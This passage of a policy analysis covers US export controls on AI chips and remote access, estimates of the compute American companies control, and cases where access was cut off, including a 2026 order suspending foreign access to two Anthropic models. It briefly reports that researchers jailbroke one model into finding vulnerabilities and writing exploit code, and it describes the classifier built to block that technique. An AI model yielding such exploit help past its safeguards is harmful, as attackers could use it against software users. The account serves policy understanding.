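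The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months after that announcement. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes industry-wide confusion about how to apply the new policy and a risk that companies would break older rules still in force.

The administration also considered new conditions for allies. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule on worldwide access to AI chips, then withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that even close allies would have had to invest more in American data centres before they could buy large quantities of chips. The draft shows that at least some officials were willing to use chip licences to bargain with friendly governments.

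In June, Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed a bill to stop China from "simply renting what they can't buy", in Gottheimer's words. The bill would make American cloud companies check whether certain foreign customers were using US data centres to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department acted on data centres in other countries that November.

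### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The new rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security filed it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

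An operator can work out whether section 744.24 applies by answering these questions:

1. Are the chips covered? The section applies to advanced AI chips such as the H100, servers that contain them, and related software and technology.
2. Is anyone exporting the chips, re-exporting them from another country, or transferring them within a foreign country? A change in how someone uses chips already installed can count as a transfer.
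3. Does the data centre serve a customer that has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo? The second group includes China, Iran and North Korea.
4. Does the computing it provides to such customers exceed 12,000,000 TPP?
5. Does the party making the transaction know this? In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the question.

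If every answer is yes, the party sending or transferring the chips needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Under it, the bureau will review licence applications case by case. This is less strict than a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, under which officials would by default refuse to let companies with Chinese parents acquire certain AI chips, even outside China.

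Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered. A data centre in Sweden could need a licence to serve a Chinese company, while one in Malaysia would not need one under this section to serve a French company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described the rule as restricting sales to data centres in embargoed countries.

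The rule doesn't overturn the 2009 opinion outright, because it still regulates chips and treats renting them out as a use of them. Suppose a Malaysian company imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers. If it now rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, no chip moves, but their use has changed, so the Malaysian company needs an American licence. It needs one even if it never dealt with an American seller. It also can't argue that American parts make up only a small share of a server built elsewhere, a defence that export law often allows for foreign-made goods.

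### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The H200 calculates at the same speed, so the 3,000 H200s on which Mistral trained Large 3 total about 47.5 million TPP, four times the threshold. If Mistral had its headquarters in Shanghai, an operator would now need a licence to supply it with a cluster of that size. The newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems provide about 40,000 TPP each, so 300 of them reach the threshold. An operator could rent out four 72-chip racks without a licence, but not five.

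The threshold limits the size of a cluster, not the size of a training run. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Falcon-180B. In a year they could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would need more than 50 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. The threshold keeps a Chinese customer far from the frontier but lets it train a respectable model slowly. A restraint agreement that limited the operations in each run could not simply copy this number, because a customer can run a smaller cluster for longer.

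The rule adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as one system, so that an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them. If an operator rented a customer 500 H100s at each of two linked data centres, each site would provide only 7.9 million TPP, but together they would provide 15.8 million, and the operator would need a licence.

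It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers who rent 500 chips each. The rule's summary refers to "companies" with headquarters in the listed countries, but its explanation of the control refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. They expect the threshold and how chips are added up to be important subjects in the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

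Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which could limit their access to new chips. The rule's wording doesn't mention a fine for continuing the service. The Commerce Department may have doubted that it could punish a service it had long described as outside its rules. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, and an operator that built its business on the 2009 opinion has good reason to contest them.

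### A licence for local companies, an exclusion for American ones

Another part of the rule affects national labs more directly. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will end up somewhere else. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published reporting instructions, which it warns may change.

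Suppose AI Singapore needs another 1,000 chips. If it asks a Singaporean operator that has none to spare, the operator's supplier must apply for an American licence and wait for a decision, which could be a refusal or an approval with conditions. Amazon could bring the same chips into Singapore after its supplier filed a report. AI Singapore would probably get its machines sooner from Amazon, and the United States would then be the home state of both the cloud provider and the chip designer. Operators from other countries are at the same disadvantage as Singaporean ones, so Mistral would need a licence to open a data centre in Singapore where Microsoft would not need one.

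The rule therefore gives labs in the five countries a reason to choose an American cloud. It still lets local operators rent the chips they already have to local labs, so the pressure should grow gradually as those chips age and operators need new ones. The pressure would be weak if the Commerce Department approved reliable local companies quickly. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). AI Singapore had also trained its early models on AWS long before the rule, which may mainly reinforce a choice that labs were already making. The rule is only weeks old, and there are no sales figures yet to measure its effect.

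Intentionally or not, the exclusion expands the American government's influence over both labs that move to an American cloud and labs that don't. A lab that moves becomes subject to the orders Washington can give its provider, while one that stays with a local operator depends on a Commerce Department licence for its next machines.

### What the rule does not do to allied labs

Section 744.24 does not restrict Mistral, Sakana, Sarvam or TII, because France, Japan, India and the Emirates are not under an American arms embargo. AI Singapore can adapt models from Alibaba without triggering the rule, since the test concerns the customer's headquarters and not where its software came from. Ownership also counts, so if a Chinese company bought a European lab, every operator serving that lab with more than about 760 H100s would have to consider the rule, even if the lab's staff and offices stayed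 in Europe.

The United States would need a new rule to make CoreWeave refuse a French lab's training run under export law. If it joined a restraint agreement, it could replace the headquarters test with a limit for every customer. Such a rule could also cover operators outside the United States, because it would apply to the chips wherever they are. The department could act quickly by issuing the rule as "interim final", which, as Johnson explains, allows it to skip much of the usual process. The rule containing the headquarters test was issued this way and took effect while the public could still comment.

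The government may not need to write another rule to restrict new chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If the Secretary added France, suppliers would need licences for Mistral's next chips, while American cloud companies in France could still import theirs. Mistral could keep using the machines it already had.

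The political obstacles are larger than the procedural ones. The US government abandoned the Diffusion Rule amid protests from allies and industry, and in March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule circulated the month before. In July 2026 it eased export controls for the Emirates. These decisions make a sudden restriction on French labs unlikely, but they also show how quickly policy changes. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a legal guide for data-centre companies, treats political trends as even more important than current controls. A lab planning a site that will need new chips for ten years can't assume that today's exemptions will last.

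### The host state's competing claim

Malaysia and Singapore have territorial authority over the data centres that the rule affects, and an American licence requirement does not remove it. Both governments have reacted cautiously. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, a Singaporean spokesperson said that the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to "circumvent or violate the laws of ...". The spokesperson showed respect for American law but did not promise to enforce it. Singapore has a lot to lose from a quarrel, since according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, the rule could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom.

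Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, has gone further in defending its own authority. At first it accepted the rule: CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia told data centres they had to comply. By 1 December, however, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with the rule, which exempts American companies from the new country licence and places the burden on everyone else.

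Host states have won such disputes before. In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American trailer maker, to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company, and the sale went ahead. In 1982 the United States banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered one subsidiary to deliver, a Dutch court ordered another to, and the United States lifted the ban within five months.

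In both cases the goods, or the factories that made them, were already in Europe, and the host state could order local managers to hand them over. Data centres differ because they regularly need new chips, which Malaysia can't order Nvidia to deliver. The United States has also threatened host states. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system.

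Malaysia could therefore order a local operator to keep serving a Chinese customer after 17 February, and American officials could not lawfully enter the building to stop it. But they could deny the operator more chips, and perhaps make chips harder to get for the rest of the country. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), and many of them presumably still need chips.

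## How much computing the United States can reach through its companies

The United States can claim authority over a machine if it is on US territory or an American company runs it. Richardson and colleagues estimated that about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity meets one of these conditions. Their survey of data centres has large gaps, but based on newer figures on AI chips, the share for AI appears to be higher, probably above 80 percent. Most of those chips are in the United States. American companies' sites abroad hold far fewer, but a lab in Paris or Singapore that wants machines near home will often have to use one of these sites.

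### The 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and took nothing directly from the tool's summaries. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment.

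The wording of the question probably affected the results. A search for sovereign projects will find those that governments sponsor or advertise but may miss ordinary expansions by Amazon or Microsoft, which would make the American share look too small.

The researchers identified the operators by starting from a list of well-known companies, including AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and checking each case. The list also includes Equinix, an American company that mostly rents out space and power for other companies' servers. Equinix could cut the power, as EcoDataCenter could in Falun, but it usually can't log in to a customer's machines. Part of the American share therefore gives the United States cruder influence than a cloud provider would.

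Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a substitute for computing capacity. Counting projects would have given a small government server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. But investment is an imprecise measure, because construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and a billion dollars spent on AI chips buys far more AI computing than a billion spent on ordinary servers. Some of the money was for data centres not yet built. Sources reported serious setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, at 12 percent of all projects and 25 percent of those in France.

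| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

On these figures, the average American-operated project was about four times as large as the average for other projects. Richardson and colleagues also write that foreign companies operated about 53 percent of the investment. That figure appears to include Chinese companies' data centres inside China, which are domestic. Chinese companies operated 1 percent of the investment outside China, so the foreign share was closer to 49 percent.

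American companies were involved in many more projects as funders, owners or hardware suppliers. With those roles included, they took part in projects worth 68 percent of all the investment and 93 percent of the AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics chips used American designs.

### From 48 percent to 76 percent

To estimate the American reach worldwide, Richardson and colleagues added the computing inside the United States to the part of the rest that American companies operate. They took the first figure, 54 percent, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. That left 46 percent abroad:

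0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.56 = 0.80

The second line uses the American share of investment in AI projects. It still relies on Synergy's figure for computing inside the United States, which measures the capacity of very large data centres of every kind, including those that store email and stream video.

The biggest gap in the data is that 36 percent of investment has no known operator. The published estimate treats all of it as non-American, and on that assumption the answer stays at 76 percent. If American companies operate the same share of it as they do of the investment with a known operator, their share abroad rises from 48 percent to 75 percent (48 ÷ 64).

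| Assumption | American share abroad | American reach worldwide | Reach, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the unknown investment is American | 48% | 76% | 80% |
| The unknown investment is divided like the rest | 75% | 89% | 88% |
| All of the unknown investment is American | 84% | 93% | 91% |
| None is American, and $180 billion of Chinese sites are missing | 32% | 69% | – |

The second row is more plausible than the third. Projects with no named operator are often still at the planning stage, and some will go to domestic companies. American cloud companies also tend to publicise their projects, so an unnamed operator may be less likely than average to be American. The best guess from these data alone is therefore between 76 and 89 percent.

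Counting any Chinese sites missing from the survey would lower the figure. Richardson and colleagues warn that some countries deliberately under-report their computing, and that their data on China are especially thin. Federal Reserve staff (2026) likewise treat figures on China's AI computing as lower bounds. The $180 billion in the table is a hypothetical omission equal to half of all the investment in the survey. Even that would lower the estimate by only seven points, because more than half of the computing is in the United States.

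The survey's age is a more serious problem for AI. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, about seven-eighths of the AI computing power sold to date was sold after Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data. They included planned projects, which makes up for some of this, but they could not have included Bruyères-le-Châtel or the Japanese data centres announced since.

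### What the Oxford census adds

Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford looked up what nine cloud companies offered in every place where they operated: three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). ITPro reports that they found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries according to ITPro, or 32 according to The Decoder. In 24 of the countries, at least some of the chips were suitable for training, while the other nine had only chips suited to running finished models.

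Of the 132 regions with AI chips, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. At least 61 of the American-run regions were outside the United States, where they made up 58 percent of all regions with AI chips. That is close to the 56 percent that Richardson and colleagues found for AI investment. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies measured different things, but both were more likely to find large, well-known companies.

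Counting cloud regions instead of chips probably understates the share of computing located in the United States. People in the industry told Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who carried out an earlier version of the census, that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. Cloud companies keep the exact numbers highly confidential. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now repeats the census by querying the providers' systems automatically, but it can still see only which chips are on offer, not how many there are. Its census also doesn't yet cover CoreWeave.

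These censuses are more useful for narrowing down where a particular lab could have trained its models. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found three cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates, none of which offered the AI chips they were looking for. TII had trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's A100s shortly before. Amazon therefore probably hosted the training in another country, unless it had A100s in the Emirates that it did not offer to the public.

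### Who has the chips in 2026

Epoch AI has since produced better figures on where AI chips are and who owns them. Its location estimates rely on customs records, which capture most shipments because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power was 78 percent, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026).

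That leaves about 18 percent in all other countries. If American companies operate 56 percent of it, as they did in the survey's AI projects, the estimate becomes:

0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56 = 0.82

If the investment with no known operator were divided in the same proportions as the rest, the result would rise to about 85 percent. The newer location figures therefore raise the estimate for AI above 80 percent, mainly because the share of chips in the United States is higher than Synergy's figure for data centres in general.

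Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about 25 percent, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips of its own design.

If 5 million H100s are a quarter of the total, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million. CoreWeave, with an estimated 852,000, would have had about 4 percent, and xAI, with about 550,000, nearly 3 percent. Together with the other five American companies, they would have had at least 78 percent of the world's AI computing power, not counting smaller American owners. The United States can also claim authority over foreign-owned chips on its territory. If it can reach nothing inside China, it can reach between 78 and 90 percent of the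 total.

Ownership is an imperfect guide to who operates the chips. Epoch AI credits rented computing to the cloud company rather than the lab that uses it, which suits the question here, but it does not track where the chips are. Microsoft also rents some machines from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. Meta owns many chips but has no cloud business that a national lab could rent from.

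There are some signs of a shift away from American ownership. Epoch AI's account of its methods notes that growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the largest American companies. It also reports that "sovereign AI", Nvidia's loose marketing term for projects meant to strengthen other countries' AI, provided 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia named France, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main sources. If other customers' purchases keep growing faster than those of the largest American companies, the American share of ownership will fall, though Nvidia will still have designed the chips.

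China's share depends on the measure. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's data, which exclude smuggled chips and anything the companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent. In a separate Epoch AI count of known clusters, those in China had 15 percent of the total performance in May 2025. None of these figures would bring the share the United States can reach through its companies much below three-quarters.

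### Countries with only American operators

A worldwide share doesn't show the large differences between countries. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries, mostly in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East, where American companies were the only source of investment linked to an operator. Chinese companies were the only source in eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese investment of this kind. American companies accounted for most of it in all of these except Namibia, where the two were equal.

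These counts cover only data centres with known operators, so a country on the American list may also have others whose operators nobody has identified. The researchers found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Sarvam's training on Yotta's machines shows that, at least in India, a domestic company runs some of the computing.

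Few countries have both American and Chinese providers, so a government that wants the two to compete for its business would usually have to attract a new company first. It could also look for a provider from a third country, but few of those sell abroad on a large scale. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports, although this figure covers all cloud services, not just AI.

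### From a country's share to one lab

Even a very high share would not mean that the United States could decide what labs do with the machines. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared where AI companies have their headquarters with where their work takes place. They found that Swiss companies held nine positions in the AI supply chain, while only one position was on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies held one position, while four were on Vietnamese territory. They concluded that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to establish government control.

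The American claim is also much stronger over machines at home than over those abroad. Of the 82 percent in the updated estimate, 72 percentage points are in the United States, where officials can enforce an order on site. The other ten are in countries whose governments may object. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate with those governments, as it did over access to data under the CLOUD Act.

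A country's total is even less informative about a particular lab. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely. Labs in the same country can also rely on different operators. In Japan, an American order to Amazon would affect the labs that use its cloud but not Sakana's project at Sakura Internet.

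The bank loan for Mistral's new data centre pays for 13,800 chips, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, or less than 0.2 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Even so, they could let Mistral train a large model without relying on an American operator.

The remaining share is also large compared with what one lab needs. If 18 percent of the world's AI computing is outside the United States and China, and American companies operate between 56 and 75 percent of that, other operators there have the equivalent of roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million H100s. Mistral used the equivalent of 3,000 to train Large 3. A lab of Mistral's size might therefore find enough machines that American companies don't operate, but most already have users, and they are spread across many sites that may be too small for a large training run.

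## Cases in which access was cut off

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using two American AI models, and gave their developer about 90 minutes to comply. In three cases from 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from an official of an international court, an Indian oil refiner and the Israeli defence ministry. None of the four cases involved a lab training a model on rented machines, but they show how quickly an American company can end a foreign customer's access, and how often a government made it do so.

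### The order to Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

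The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

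The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, even Americans, whom the ban didn't cover. Its older models stayed available, and most customers could have gone back to one the same evening.

*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

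### The reason for the order

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. By prompting the model, they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic considered this a minor finding. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

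Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

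He also explained that other departments had not reviewed the order, because no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licence applications, but the Commerce Department can send a letter like this one without their approval. The State Department, which would normally worry most about offending allies, therefore had no required part in a decision that cut off every ally.

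### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an export rule meant to keep goods and technology from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

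The second ground is an odd basis for an order that applied equally to people from France and Japan. Both grounds also require an export, and whether there was one is doubtful. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the model's parameters or code. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

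The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling answers is a little like shipping the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code.

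On 18 June, members of Congress questioned the department about the action in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which made most of the company's request moot.

Despite these legal doubts, users lost access because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, while objecting to it publicly. A provider that faces criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before challenging it, so even an order with a weak legal basis can be effective until a court suspends it.

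The letter also makes the published export rules a less reliable guide for foreign labs. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without first publishing a rule. If officials were willing to stretch the law that far again, they might try to stop a single customer's training by sending a private letter to CoreWeave.

### How allied governments reacted

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that advanced models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe a trusted partner and used the dispute to press for quick adoption of measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*,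 2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the U.S. restrictions, "Nobody has done anything wrong", but added that Canada and others would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it is "never a good idea to have one option".

The G7 leaders met in France the following week, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the guests. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron was glad American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models but called their response "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for French AI in case it did. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks on giving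 Europeans access through "trusted partners".

The press took the order as proof that the United States had a "kill switch" for foreign users of its AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described the order as the first time Washington had effectively used one. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council treated it as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

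The complaints in these reports were about losing access to a finished product, which is what most countries buy from American AI companies. The reports quote no government as worrying about a lab's training runs.

### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so this step did little for the allies. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

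Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. Customers had no say at either stage.

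Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests to Fable 5. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. For future models that surpass the most advanced existing ones in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give officials more access before release and to have its own staff help them run tests. Some of these commitments extended cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier.

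Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The government had used its power to stop the model and obtained a different version of it, along with a larger role in the release of later models. This is better evidence that a veto can be used to steer a lab than anything known about the cloud companies' contracts. However, the case involves an American lab, whose managers the government can prosecute, and the changes concerned safeguards and release. The published terms do not affect how large a model Anthropic may train or what it is for.

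Other developers seem to have learned from the episode. After a request from the government, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to officials and ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing". But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the system.

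### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. A few months earlier the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan, and by mid-May he had lost his email and banks had frozen his accounts, according to the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (PBS News, 2025). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

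Only one man at the ICC lost his mailbox, so the common account that Microsoft cut off the court is compatible with Microsoft's denial. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the ICC.

Microsoft's wording does not make clear who disconnected Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft suspended the account after consulting the court and later changed its policies. If so, the company had some choice about how to comply, even though the sanctions came from its own government.

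### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds about 49 percent. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office software. Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend the services. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored them about a week after the suspension, before the court had ruled.

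EU sanctions mattered even though neither Nayara nor Microsoft is based in the EU, because Microsoft has large European subsidiaries that must obey them, and the company apparently preferred to be careful. A lab that rents from a hyperscaler therefore has to consider the provider's state, the host state and every other government whose penalties the hyperscaler fears.

The case also shows that a customer can sometimes resist being cut off. Microsoft has a large business in India, so it could not easily ignore an Indian court. A lab in a large market has the same advantage, at least when the US government has not ordered the provider to refuse service.

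### The Israeli defence ministry

The third case began in August 2025, when the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story and was disabling some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

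Microsoft was enforcing its own policy against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and no government had ordered it to act. The customer was the defence ministry of a close American ally.

Microsoft said that it never looked at the ministry's content. It relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, which showed the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A provider can therefore sometimes confirm a suspicion about a customer from records it already has. But Microsoft acted only after a newspaper told it what to look for, so a provider asked to detect a forbidden training run might need a similar tip.

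### The four cases compared

| Case | Reason for the cut-off | What the customer lost | Speed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | State order: US export controls | Access to two AI models | About 90 minutes | Controls withdrawn after 18 days, on conditions |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | State order: US sanctions on one person | Email account | Within about three months of the sanctions | Prosecutor moved to a Swiss provider |
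| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Company caution about EU sanctions | Email and office software | A few days | Restored about a week later, after Nayara sued |
| Israeli defence ministry, September 2025 | Company policy | Some cloud storage and AI services | About six weeks after the review began | Microsoft disabled the services and continued its review |

Only two of the four cutoffs resulted from American government orders, and one of those orders concerned a single official. The June 2026 order is the only one that cut off citizens of allied countries in general. People who count all four as uses of an American kill switch are therefore overcounting, though a customer who loses a service may not care much who made the decision.

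### From a lost service to a lost training run

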